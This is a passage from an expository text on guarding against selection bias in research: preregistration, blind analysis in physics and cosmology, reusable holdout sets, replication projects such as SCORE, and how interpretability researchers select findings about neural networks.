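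Supporters of preregistration generally accept this and reply that it is meant for a narrower problem. Gelman, who shares some of the doubts, sees an indirect benefit, which is that researchers have less reason to run poor studies if it is harder to get impressive results from them. Registered Reports can also help with theory more directly. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (2025) points out that supporters and opponents of a theory can agree during the review on what it predicts and what would count as a fair test. This makes it harder for supporters to explain away a failure afterwards, or for opponents to dismiss a success.

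Rubin makes two objections to preregistration that concern severity, the chance that a test would have exposed a false claim. One is that preregistration is unnecessary on Popper's account, which doesn't consider selection. But critics still need to know about failed tests, and a public register is one of the few places where they might learn of them.

Rubin's other objection concerns deviations from the plan. Many supporters describe preregistration as "a plan, not a prison", and Daniël Lakens argues that researchers should depart from a plan when this makes their conclusions more valid. Suppose the district planned to compare average scores, but a few pupils' scores are so extreme that comparing ranks would be more suitable. With other pupils, it might have kept to the plan or changed something else. As with other forking paths, nobody can list all the changes it would have made. Rubin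 concludes that readers can learn no more about severity from a plan that allows such deviations than from no plan.

As he says, nobody can calculate the error rate of the changed procedure, but sticking to a bad plan does not guarantee a 5% rate either, because that figure assumes that the test suits the data. The district can reduce this problem by writing the rule for switching into the plan, which makes the switch part of the procedure. Alternatively, it can report both the planned and the changed analysis, as Bennett and colleagues did when their sample contained too few articles from the lowest-ranked journals to analyse separately. The deviation hardly matters if the two analyses agree, and if they disagree, readers at least know that the conclusion depends on a decision the researchers made after seeing the data.

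Maziarz argues that even perfect preregistered plans would not change scientists' incentives. Journals favor novel results, and results often depend on small details of design. Experienced researchers can guess which details will help them and preregister those, a practice Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". In a drug trial, they might choose a sugar pill over a placebo that imitates the drug's side effects. Patients who notice no side effects may guess that they are not getting the drug and report less improvement, which makes the drug look better. Each team follows its plan honestly, but researchers across the field try one design after another, and journals fill with conflicting results.

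The problem is real, but Maziarz supports it with examples and does not measure how common it is. Preregistration also makes it easier to see. If 20 teams register trials of the same useless treatment and one succeeds, readers can find the other 19 and calculate whether chance could explain the success. Maziarz answers that the trials will differ in design, so this calculation is not enough. However, if a drug appears to work only in trials that compare it with a placebo, the conflict between trials is informative, and readers can use the registered plans to look for its cause. Registered Reports also change the incentives to some extent, because authors no longer need a striking result to get published. They still need a question that interests the editor, so they keep some incentive to seek novelty.

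Preregistration allows researchers to report unexpected findings, although some researchers worry that people who must follow a plan will ignore them and make fewer discoveries. Registered Reports can include exploratory analyses, and 45 of the 98 studies in the Edinburgh parapsychology registry were exploratory from the start. The researchers who noticed Viagra's effect on erections could have reported it just as freely after preregistering their trial, as long as they said that they had not set out to test it. Preregistered studies also do not seem to attract less interest. Those that van den Akker and colleagues examined received an average of 18.3 citations, compared with 15.1 for the matched studies.

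The objection that preregistration takes time is harder to dismiss. A detailed plan for a trial with many outcomes takes a lot of work, and Brodeur and colleagues note that this is hardest on researchers with few resources, such as those early in their careers. A researcher who spends weeks planning one test also has less time to explore. If a study is meant to find hypotheses, a short note labeling it exploratory may be enough, and she can save the binding plan for the study that tests what she finds.

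## Blind analysis and held-out data

Researchers who file a plan before the data arrive cannot anticipate every faulty instrument, odd score or bug in the code. Blind analysis and held-out data let them deal with these problems as they find them. In a blind analysis, researchers work with the data but cannot see the result until they have made all their decisions about the analysis. With held-out data, they explore one part of the data freely, then test what they found on another part they have not touched.

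### Hiding the answer

In *Blind analysis*, an article in *Nature*, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt a method that particle physicists already used. Christensen, writing for a research-transparency group, quotes their procedure, which has four steps:

1. One investigator, or preferably a computer program, secretly alters the data or the labels.
2. The analysts use the altered version to find bugs and to settle exclusions and corrections.
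3. They agree that they are confident enough to publish the result, whatever it turns out to be.
4. They undo the alteration and report the result. They label any further analyses "post-blind".

Suppose the school district has tested its reading app on 400 pupils, with another 400 for comparison. A data manager writes a program that calculates the gain from the app but shows the analyst only

shown value = s × true value + c

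where c is a secret random number and s is secretly either 1 or −1. In this example, s is −1 and c is 0.70. The analyst tries three rules for excluding pupils.

| Rule | True value (hidden) | Shown value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Drop pupils who changed schools | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Also drop pupils who rarely used the app | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The analyst can see that the exclusions matter, but not whether they make the app look better or worse. She has to decide on other grounds, so she keeps everyone because the pupils who give up on the app may be the weakest readers. The manager then reveals s and c, and she calculates the true value, (0.58 − 0.70)/(−1) = 0.12. The standard error is 0.071, so p is 0.09. She reports this, although either exclusion would have given her a significant gain.

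Without the secret sign, the analyst would have seen the values 0.82, 0.91 and 1.00. She still would not have known the answer, but she would have known that each exclusion raised it. The secret number must also come from a wide enough range. In *A lab-based test of the gravitational redshift with a miniature clock network* (2022), physicists drew it from a range ten times the size of the expected effect.

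The manager could instead shuffle the labels that show which pupils used the app. Any gap between the groups is then due to chance, and the analyst can settle her exclusions without learning anything about the effect. If the app does nothing and the district assigned it at random, the scores contain no information about who used it, so the final test keeps its 5% false-positive rate whatever rule she chooses from the scores alone. However, shuffling also hides things she may need to know, such as whether app users were more likely than other pupils to miss the test.

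According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Stephan Schlamminger spent ten years repeating a French measurement of the gravitational constant and worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards the French one. A colleague therefore subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the metal masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger was about to open the envelope in 2022 when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He could correct for it without knowing whether the correction would move his result towards the French value or away from it. He opened the envelope in July 2024, and his result was two or three hundredths of a per cent below the French one. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives an uncertainty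 for the new measurement that is many times smaller than this gap. The team spent nearly two more years on analysis, no longer blind, before publishing.

### Millikan and the charge of the electron

The usual argument for blinding in physics is a story about Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge in 1913 by watching charged drops of oil. His value was about 0.6% too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Richard Feynman later said that each new measurement came out a little higher than the last until the results settled at the right value. He explained that physicists looked for a mistake when their number was well above Millikan's and looked less hard when it was close to his. If he was right, this would be a clear case of asymmetric scrutiny.

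The published values do not fit the story well. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists them with their stated uncertainties, and the table shows some of them. The modern value is 1.602.

| Year | Researchers | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.592 ± 0.003 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.592 ± 0.002 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.599 ± 0.005 |
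| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.603 ± 0.001 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.603 ± 0.001 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.585 ± 0.003 |

*Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) repeats Feynman's account and cites the values from 1928, 1929 and 1931. Those values do rise steadily, but the rise took three years and ended slightly above the modern value. The rise also came with a new method that did not depend on the viscosity of air. DavePhD, a contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, quotes a 1935 review that openly presents Millikan's value and the X-ray value as rivals, more than 7 parts in 1,000 apart. So physicists had noticed the conflict and were trying to explain it.

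The evidence that expectation caused a drift is therefore weak. Only Wadlund's result looks suspicious, since it matches Millikan's almost exactly and lies about four times its stated uncertainty below the modern value. Someone may have withheld or "corrected" a high result before 1928, but a list of published values cannot show that. The evidence that Millikan selected his own data is better. Jeng reports in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that Millikan wrote that he had reported every drop from 60 consecutive days, but that his notebook shows he left some out, including a few whose charges were too far from the value he believed.

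Jeng also describes stronger cases of expectation affecting results. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron that they expected to equal 1. They got 1.02, although the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing about their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

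Fairbank's group measured electric charges on small metal spheres and found −0.343, 0.001 and 0.328 times the electron's charge, very close to the multiples of one third expected with free quarks. Other laboratories found no free quarks. The group then added a secret offset to its original data and recalculated the charges blind. This time it got 0.189 and 0.253, which fit no major theory. The comparison is unusually direct because the same people analysed the same data with and without blinding, but it covers only a few spheres.

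In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman (2005) looked for a general pattern in past measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They used a statistic that should be about 83 if the measurements scatter around a value as widely as their stated errors imply. It was 131 around the averages published before each measurement and 250 around the modern values, so the measurements tended to be closer to what physicists already believed than to the modern values. An undetected flaw in shared methods could also produce this pattern, and Klein and Roodman had picked the four quantities themselves. They could not say for certain whether bias affected the results.

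### Particle physics and cosmology

Small biases are a particular concern in particle physics, where researchers search for rare events by applying a series of selection rules, called cuts, to remove background events that resemble the signal. Klein and Roodman imagine 2,500 background events and ten cuts that should each keep 90% of them. If the physicists adjust the cuts while watching the result, and each cut keeps just 1% more events than it should, the surplus looks like a signal about three standard errors above zero.

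To prevent this, physicists can hide all events in the region where the signal would appear, a method called the hidden signal box. Around 1990, a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory used it to search for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon. The team set its cuts using events outside the box, then opened the box and found it empty. The KTeV team, which measured a tiny difference between matter and antimatter, instead hid its result with a secret offset and sign like the district's. The team had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating its errors, but kept the offset secret until a week before announcing the result. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory counted events, so its team hid the true count by mixing in an unknown number of extra events and removing an unknown share of the total.

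Cosmologists now often blind their analyses too. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) reports that a large collaboration dropped one group of galaxies while still blind, after which the data passed all of its consistency tests. Once the collaboration had seen the results, it confirmed that leaving these galaxies out had made no meaningful difference. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) lists the dates on which the team looked at its results, the conditions it had set for looking, and the changes it made later. According to *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025), comparable galaxy surveys changed little or nothing in their analyses after unblinding. These papers show that large teams can follow the procedure, but they do not show how much bias it prevented. MacCoun and Perlmutter say that future research should test how well blinding works.

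### How blinding fails

Some effects are obvious even in blinded data. If the app raised scores by three standard deviations, a chart of all the scores would have two humps, and the analyst could tell without labels who had used the app. The BABAR experiment had a similar problem when it studied particles called B mesons. A secret offset hid the number it was measuring, but analysts could still see the effect by comparing charts of decay times for the mesons and their antiparticles. To hide it, BABAR at first reversed one of the charts and shifted both by a secret amount. Later it combined the two charts instead.

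Blinding can also make researchers miss something important. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team concentrated on reducing background while looking for a rare decay. After another laboratory announced a signal about 100 times stronger than the previous limit, the physicist found it in his own data, where he could have seen it on the first day. Searches for unknown particles are hard to blind because nobody knows which part of the data to hide.

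Analysts can accidentally learn the labels or results that were hidden from them. The district's analyst could identify the app users from a file of login times. For *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026), an outsider prepared three versions of the data, two of them false, but the main authors accidentally learned which was real near the end of the project. They disclosed this and said it had not influenced any of their choices, but readers cannot check that claim. Blinding may give only partial protection when researchers reuse data they know. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2025) could hide only the final estimates, because the collaboration had already seen the main data in an earlier analysis.

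Physicists disagree about what to do if they find a mistake after unblinding. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) says a collaboration must accept the result without changing any step for the analysis to be fully blind. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong, and ask researchers to disclose the changes they make. Their approach is more sensible for a plain error, but researchers may look for errors only when they dislike the result.

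They may also abandon the study. If the district unblinds a disappointing result and never publishes it, the blinding does not help readers. An agreement to publish works only if someone can enforce it, so blinding also needs a public register or a journal's promise to publish. Blinding does not correct a faulty instrument or a false assumption either, and Millikan would have used the same wrong value for the viscosity of air in a blind analysis.

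### One untouched test set

Researchers can also hide part of the data and explore the rest. For example, the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory developed one search on 10% of its data and excluded that part from the final results. In machine learning, researchers usually fit a model to a training set and measure its accuracy on a separate test set, also called a holdout.

An untouched holdout gives an unbiased check because its random quirks did not influence the choice of model or hypothesis. If the district explores its outcomes in half of its pupils and finds a gain in spelling, it can test that gain on the other half, as it would in a second trial on new pupils. The final test has less power because it includes only half as many pupils.

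The check is unbiased only the first time. If the spelling result fails and the district tries vocabulary on the same pupils, it is starting to select results that suit the holdout. It could correct for a list of tests fixed in advance, but correcting is harder if each result determines the next test. Ten yes-or-no results can lead to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different next analyses. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that the chance of a misleading result can then be up to 1,024 times what it would be for an analysis fixed beforehand.

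A simulation with random numbers showed that using holdout data to choose a model's variables can inflate its accuracy on that data. The simulation had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables and a label chosen by coin flip, so no model could truly predict more than 50% of the labels. The simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard error, and combined 500 of them into a model. The model was over 63% accurate on the holdout data but only 50% accurate on fresh data.

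The 63% can be calculated directly. About 32% of useless variables pass the threshold in each set, and half of those that pass in both agree in direction, which leaves 10,000 × 0.32² × ½, or about 500. Their average correlation with the label in the holdout is about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. One such variable barely helps prediction, but the correlations of all 500 add up to 7.6, compared with random variation of √500, or 22.4. The model's total therefore favours the correct label by 0.34 standard deviations on average, so the model is right 63% of the time.

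### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which makes a holdout last longer by revealing less about it. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can only question the holdout through the algorithm. She might ask how accurate a model is. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It calculates the accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
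3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold. The noise keeps any answer from depending much on a single example, so the analyst cannot gradually fit a model to the holdout's quirks. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. In the experiment with random numbers, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good model.

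The mathematical guarantee requires much more data than the experiment used. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them expose a large disagreement, but the constants are large. For 10,000 questions, a budget of 100 disagreements and a 95% chance that all answers are within 0.05 of the truth, the published formula requires more than 800 million examples. Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

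Ordinary reuse of held-out data often does less damage than worst-case theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites an analysis of many machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting to test sets. The theory assumes an analyst who exploits every quirk of the data, but most competitors are trying to build good models. Reuse may be riskier when feedback is more detailed. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) reports successful attacks on four language-model benchmarks that give separate scores for several criteria, but leaves open how often normal development causes the same problem.

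Adding noise cannot fix a holdout set that has already influenced the analysis. If the district looks at data from all the pupils to choose its outcomes before splitting them into two halves, the second half has already affected that choice. Splitting the data also fails to expose a flaw that affects both halves, such as markers knowing which pupils had used the app. And the district can still decide not to publish if it dislikes the result of the final test.

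## Replication

Preregistration, blind analysis and held-out data all depend on the researchers who made the finding. Once they publish it, other people can check it too. The Center for Open Science, in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), distinguishes three ways to do this:

- A reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data.
- A robustness check applies other defensible analyses to the same data.
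- A replication tests the same question on independent data.

Researchers have often used these words interchangeably. Some of the Center's own "reproducibility projects" collected new data, so they were replications by these definitions. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* covers 49 papers on large projects of this kind, and only 23 of those papers clearly defined "reproducibility".

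### What each check can expose

| Check | Selection it can expose | Selection it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Errors in code or reporting that survived because the result was welcome | An analysis that researchers chose for its result |
| Robustness check | A result that depends on one choice of exclusions, outcome or model | A lucky sample, a convenient stopping point or unpublished studies |
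| Replication | Any result that depended on luck in the original data | A flaw that both studies share |

Suppose the school district's analyst tried a dozen exclusion rules and reported the one that gave the largest gain in spelling. Anyone who runs her code on her data will get the same gain. A robustness check will probably expose the problem, because the gain will shrink or vanish under most of the other rules. But if the district ran four trials and published only the best, the gain may survive every reasonable analysis of that trial, and only a test on new pupils is likely to reveal that it was luck. Replication therefore exposes more kinds of selection than either of the other checks, but a failed replication does not show which kind occurred, or whether any did.

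### Why selected results shrink

Even an honest study of a real effect will usually exaggerate it if people pay attention only when the result is significant. Suppose the app's true effect is one standard error, which is a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in a trial with 100 pupils per group. The z-scores from many such trials would follow a bell curve centred on 1. A trial has to be lucky to pass 1.96, and the chance of this is

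1 − Φ(0.96) ≈ 0.17

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. If φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, the average z-score of the trials that pass is

1 + φ(0.96)/[1 − Φ(0.96)] = 1 + 0.252/0.169 ≈ 2.5

The significant trials therefore show an average gain of about 0.35, two and a half times the true gain. The luck that helped the original reach significance does not carry over to an identical replication, whose z-score again averages 1 and passes 1.96 only about 17% of the time. A researcher who took the published effect at face value would expect the replication to pass about 70% of the time. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) warns against judging replicability this way.

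van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the exaggeration gets worse as power falls. With 80% power, significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about 1.1, and with 50% power by about 1.4. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives a factor of 2.9 for a power of 0.13, the median in its analysis of randomised trials. Confidence intervals suffer too. In the example with a true effect of one standard error, only about 84% of the 95% intervals from significant trials contain the true value.

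A stricter threshold would reduce false positives but make the exaggeration worse. If the app trials had to reach p < 0.005, those that passed would average 3.2 standard errors instead of 2.5. van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinking estimates towards zero instead. If the true effects of reading apps vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and the trial's standard error is s, the best estimate is

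published estimate × τ²/(τ² + s²)

When τ equals s, this correction halves the estimate, from 2.5 standard errors to 1.25. It is only as accurate as the assumption about how much true effects vary.

### What a failed replication shows

In the app example, an identical replication fails 83% of the time if the effect is real and 95% of the time if it is not. A failure multiplies the odds of a real effect by 0.83/0.95, or 0.87, so it is only very weak evidence that the effect is absent.

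A larger sample helps, but replicators often base its size on the published effect. To have 80% power to detect the published gain of 0.35, the district would need about 125 pupils per group. With groups of that size, the power to detect the true gain of 0.14 would be only 20%.

Vu (2023) showed that basing a replication's power on the published effect makes replication rates fall short of their target, even without p-hacking or selective publication. Suppose every original study had 80% power, and replicators take the significant results and aim for 90% power to detect each published effect. About 81% of the replications would succeed, although every effect is real. The studies that by chance overestimate their effects the most get the smallest replications, which fail more often and lower the average success rate.

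### The Open Science Collaboration and SCORE

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group that included Brian Nosek, reported its attempts to replicate 100 psychology studies. The New York Times (2026) reports that 39% matched the original results. According to *Manipulating the Alpha Level Cannot Cure Significance Testing*, the average effect fell from 0.403 to 0.197. The project made failed replications a prominent topic in psychology, but it covered only that discipline.

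A much broader programme, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded it, hoping to learn whether people or software could predict which findings would hold up. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, published between 2009 and 2018.

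On the main criterion, a replication succeeded if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By this measure, 151 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and the success rate was 49.3% when each paper counted equally. Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

Tyner and colleagues applied twelve other criteria, and the success rate for papers ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across all thirteen. The highest rate came from pooling the original and the replication and testing whether the combined result was significant. This test is generous because every original result was already positive. The lowest rate came from testing whether the original estimate lay inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. A replication can fail this test because its estimate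 is larger than the original, or because its estimate is slightly smaller but very precise. Under the "small telescopes" criterion, a replication fails only if it rules out every effect that the original study would have had at least a 33% chance of detecting. About 69% of papers passed.

Effect sizes show the shrinkage more clearly. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, fell by 82%. About 80% of papers had smaller effects in the replication.

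A success rate of around half could occur even if every effect were real but exaggerated. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the published effect, but a replication with that power would detect an effect 40% as large only 45% of the time.

But exaggeration cannot be the whole explanation. In 9.7% of papers, the replication found a significant result with the opposite pattern. Chance would produce this only about 2.5% of the time if there were no effect, and less often if the original claim were true. Some of these replications must have differed from the originals in a way that mattered, such as the setting or the people studied, or contained errors of their own.

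van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed 225 pairs of studies from SCORE. They first ran calculations with known true effects and found that one original and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether a replication succeeded, especially when the effect is small or absent. They therefore combined each pair to estimate a single effect. Depending on the method, they could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs.

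The 81.3% comes from a standard method that treats the original study as unbiased. This method's calculated false-positive rate could exceed 70%, because it always included a statistically significant original study. A method that corrected for this selection of significant results performed best overall and gave 72.9%. Many SCORE claims that failed on the main criterion may therefore describe real but small effects.

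Tyner and colleagues selected only positive results for replication, which would cause some shrinkage. But when they collected every result from 200 papers, 89.6% were significant, so this selection excluded only about a tenth of the published results. Most of the shrinkage must have other causes, such as selection before publication or differences between the studies, and SCORE does not separate these.

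### Reproducing and reanalysing the same data

Two companion studies checked published findings without new data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and obtained author-provided data for only 144 (24%). They rebuilt some other datasets from public sources and tested 143 papers. They reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, counting a result as approximate if it was within 15% of the original effect or 0.05 of the original p-value.

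The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that approximate reproduction succeeded 91% of the time when both data and code were available, and 38% of the time when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset. Some of these failures may reflect vague descriptions of the method rather than wrong results. But nobody can rule out a convenient coding error in a paper whose data are unavailable, and most papers fell into that group.

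*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026) reports reanalyses of data from 100 published studies, each by at least five independent analysts. The reanalysed effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 34% of cases, and within 0.20 in 57%. Conclusions agreed more often, with 74% of reanalyses reaching the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% finding no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% finding the opposite effect. Selective reporting could explain some of the disagreement, but many-analyst studies show that researchers also disagree when they have little reason to select their findings.

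According to the Center for Open Science, the measures of credibility in SCORE were only weakly related, so a successful reproduction is weak evidence that a finding will replicate.

### Flaws that replicate

New data do not help if the method is at fault. If the district's markers know who used the app and mark those pupils generously, every further trial will show the same gain and make the district more confident in it. Tyner and colleagues warn that two studies can support the same wrong interpretation because they share a faulty measure or a hidden third factor. Interpretability researchers face the same risk. If a tool produces convincing patterns even in randomised networks, which lack the learned mechanism under study, it will keep producing them in new networks.

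A replication can expose such a flaw only if it changes the part of the method that might be producing the result. If the gain disappears when the markers don't know which pupils used the app, biased marking probably explains the original gain. An exact copy of the original trial could not reveal this, however many pupils took part.

### Choosing what to replicate

Someone also has to decide which findings to replicate. *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* recalls a suggestion from around 2006 that a committee of respected scientists should replicate classic findings, especially ones that researchers already suspected were false. This could be a good use of limited money, but the failure rate would be a poor guide to psychology as a whole. Replicators could even pick likely failures on purpose. In SCORE, groups of people predicted whether findings would replicate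 with 76% to 78% accuracy, according to the Center for Open Science.

SCORE reduced this problem by drawing papers at random, but could not eliminate it, because which papers were replicated still depended on the teams' expertise, time and money. Teams started replications of 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Psychology papers made up about 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed ones. The success rate would have been 41% if all 34 unfinished replications had failed and 58% if all had succeeded. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 1,300 papers that no team attempted would have replicated.

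Replication rates also reveal little about unpublished studies. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of an app whose true effect is one standard error, and 17 results are significant. Replicators who choose only significant results will work from the same 17 whether journals publish all 100 trials or only those 17. Vu therefore considers the replication rate a poor measure of the main form of selective publication, in which nonsignificant results go unpublished.

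### Replicators who prefer a failure

Replicators also prefer some results to others. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) argue in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that journals and colleagues pay more attention to failed replications than to successful ones, which gives replicators a reason to want a failure. They call the motivated pursuit of null results "null hacking". It can be easier than p-hacking, since a careless measurement or a poorly timed treatment will usually hide an effect.

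Their example comes from their own field. In 2011, Bryan and other colleagues reported that people were more likely to vote after a survey that asked about "being a voter" than after one that asked about "voting". The original experiments took place just before two prominent elections. Gerber and colleagues found no effect in a replication with more than 14 times as many people, but they ran it before primary elections, nearly half of which were uncontested. They ran a second replication before more prominent elections and again reported no effect.

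Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data from the second replication, in which Gerber and colleagues had adjusted for 95 variables. Many of these variables were closely related, which made the estimate depend heavily on a small group of participants. Gerber and colleagues had also included people who took the survey on election day, some of whom had probably already voted. Bryan and colleagues ran 1,200 versions of the analysis, including versions with these choices. The effect was significant in 42% of all versions, and the median estimated rise in turnout was 2.9 percentage points. When they shuffled the data to remove any real effect, only 3.4% of the shuffled datasets gave as many significant results.

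The reanalysis shows that the reported failure depended on debatable choices, but it is weaker evidence that the original effect is real. Bryan and colleagues were defending their own finding, as they acknowledge, and they chose which versions of the analysis to include after looking at some of the results. They also used one-sided tests. For the day before the election alone, their simplest analysis gave p = 0.036, which would be 0.072 in the usual two-sided test. They do not show that Gerber and colleagues wanted the replication to fail, and they say they are not judging most replicators' motives.

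A replicator can preregister choices that make an effect hard to detect, so preregistration alone does not prevent a biased replication. A better safeguard is for the original researchers and the replicators to agree on the design before the data exist, as they can during the review of a Registered Report, because neither side yet knows which choices will favour it.

Suppose a sceptical university agrees to replicate the district's spelling result. The two sides could settle on the dictation, markers who do not know which pupils used the app, 800 pupils per group and a single test. This sample gives about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.14. If the estimate were zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.10. Both sides would then have good evidence against a gain of 0.14, though not against a smaller one.

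SCORE came close to this arrangement. Before each replication began, independent reviewers examined the plan, as did at least one original author if any was willing. The team then preregistered the approved plan. Hostile or careless design is so less likely to explain SCORE's failed replications than those in projects without such review. But because every team followed this procedure, the results cannot show how much difference it made. Original authors can also refuse to take part, or insist on conditions so narrow that no affordable study could meet them.

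## How interpretability findings are chosen

Interpretability researchers can get new data far more easily than a school district can. They can record every number inside a neural network, rerun it on any text and alter any part of it, often within minutes. They can therefore produce candidate findings with very little effort. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, and Anthropic has found millions of features in one version of Claude.

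### From a large pool to a few examples

A researcher who wants to explain how a language model outputs the correct country for a city first has to choose which unit to study. She could study single neurons, features from a sparse autoencoder, or larger parts of the network. If she compares these units, the result also depends on her method. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed where they measured activity and how they estimated each unit's effect, and found that a computation can then be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

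The researcher then writes prompts. "Paris is in" and "Which country is Paris in?" may activate different parts of the network, and the network may process famous capitals differently from small towns. The choice of text can also change what a neuron seems to mean. Shone and Dunlap cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset.

To find out which units matter, a researcher has to intervene on them. She can switch a unit off, or she can replace its activity with its activity from another prompt, a method called activation patching. The two methods can give different results. Switching off an important unit sometimes changes nothing because other units take over, which researchers call the hydra effect.

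She also needs a metric, such as the model's accuracy or the probability it gives the right answer, and a threshold for how large an effect must be before a unit counts as part of the circuit. With three kinds of unit, two sets of prompts, two interventions, three metrics and three thresholds, she has 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 possible analyses. As with other forking paths, even if she runs only one of them, she may have chosen it based on what she saw in the data.

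Finally, the researcher picks which examples to show. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The model has 307,200 neurons, so that is still more than 5,000. A researcher could therefore fill a paper with ten clear examples whether 1.7% of the neurons are interpretable or nearly all of them are. Such examples show that interpretable neurons exist, but they are almost no evidence of how common those neurons are.

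Anthropic's best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, but a random sample of features would be more representative. According to a comment on the blog post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, Anthropic's online catalogue also shows 1,000 randomly selected features from each run, which readers can use to judge what an ordinary feature looks like.

### Why a readable story is a preferred result

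Interpretability researchers usually hope to find an explanation that people can understand, whatever it turns out to be. This preference is partly legitimate, since the field exists to produce understanding. It becomes a problem when researchers treat an explanation's clarity as evidence that it is true.

Some metrics reward clarity directly. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a change to language model design that raised the share of apparently interpretable neurons from 35% to 60%. A neuron counted as interpretable if a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activated it. This measures how easily people form a hypothesis, not whether it is correct. The change may also have made some of the remaining features harder to interpret, which the metric would not detect.

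A neuron that is easy to interpret may be unimportant to the network. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) describes an experiment in which DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers. Some of the neurons responded to one recognisable class, such as cats, which made them the obvious ones to put in a paper. Deleting them made little difference to the networks' performance. Researchers who had studied only these neurons would have learned little about how the networks worked.

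A unit that seems to have a clear meaning can also seem less clear when researchers examine it again. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Teams that mapped the same model's features also reported different results.

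Researchers may stop looking before they find a second explanation of a circuit that fits as well as the first. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research on people's preference for a single coherent explanation and their need for a definite conclusion. A researcher with one good explanation has little reason to look for another. Yudkowsky would call this motivated stopping if the researcher would have kept searching after finding an ugly explanation.

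### Hand-picked circuits

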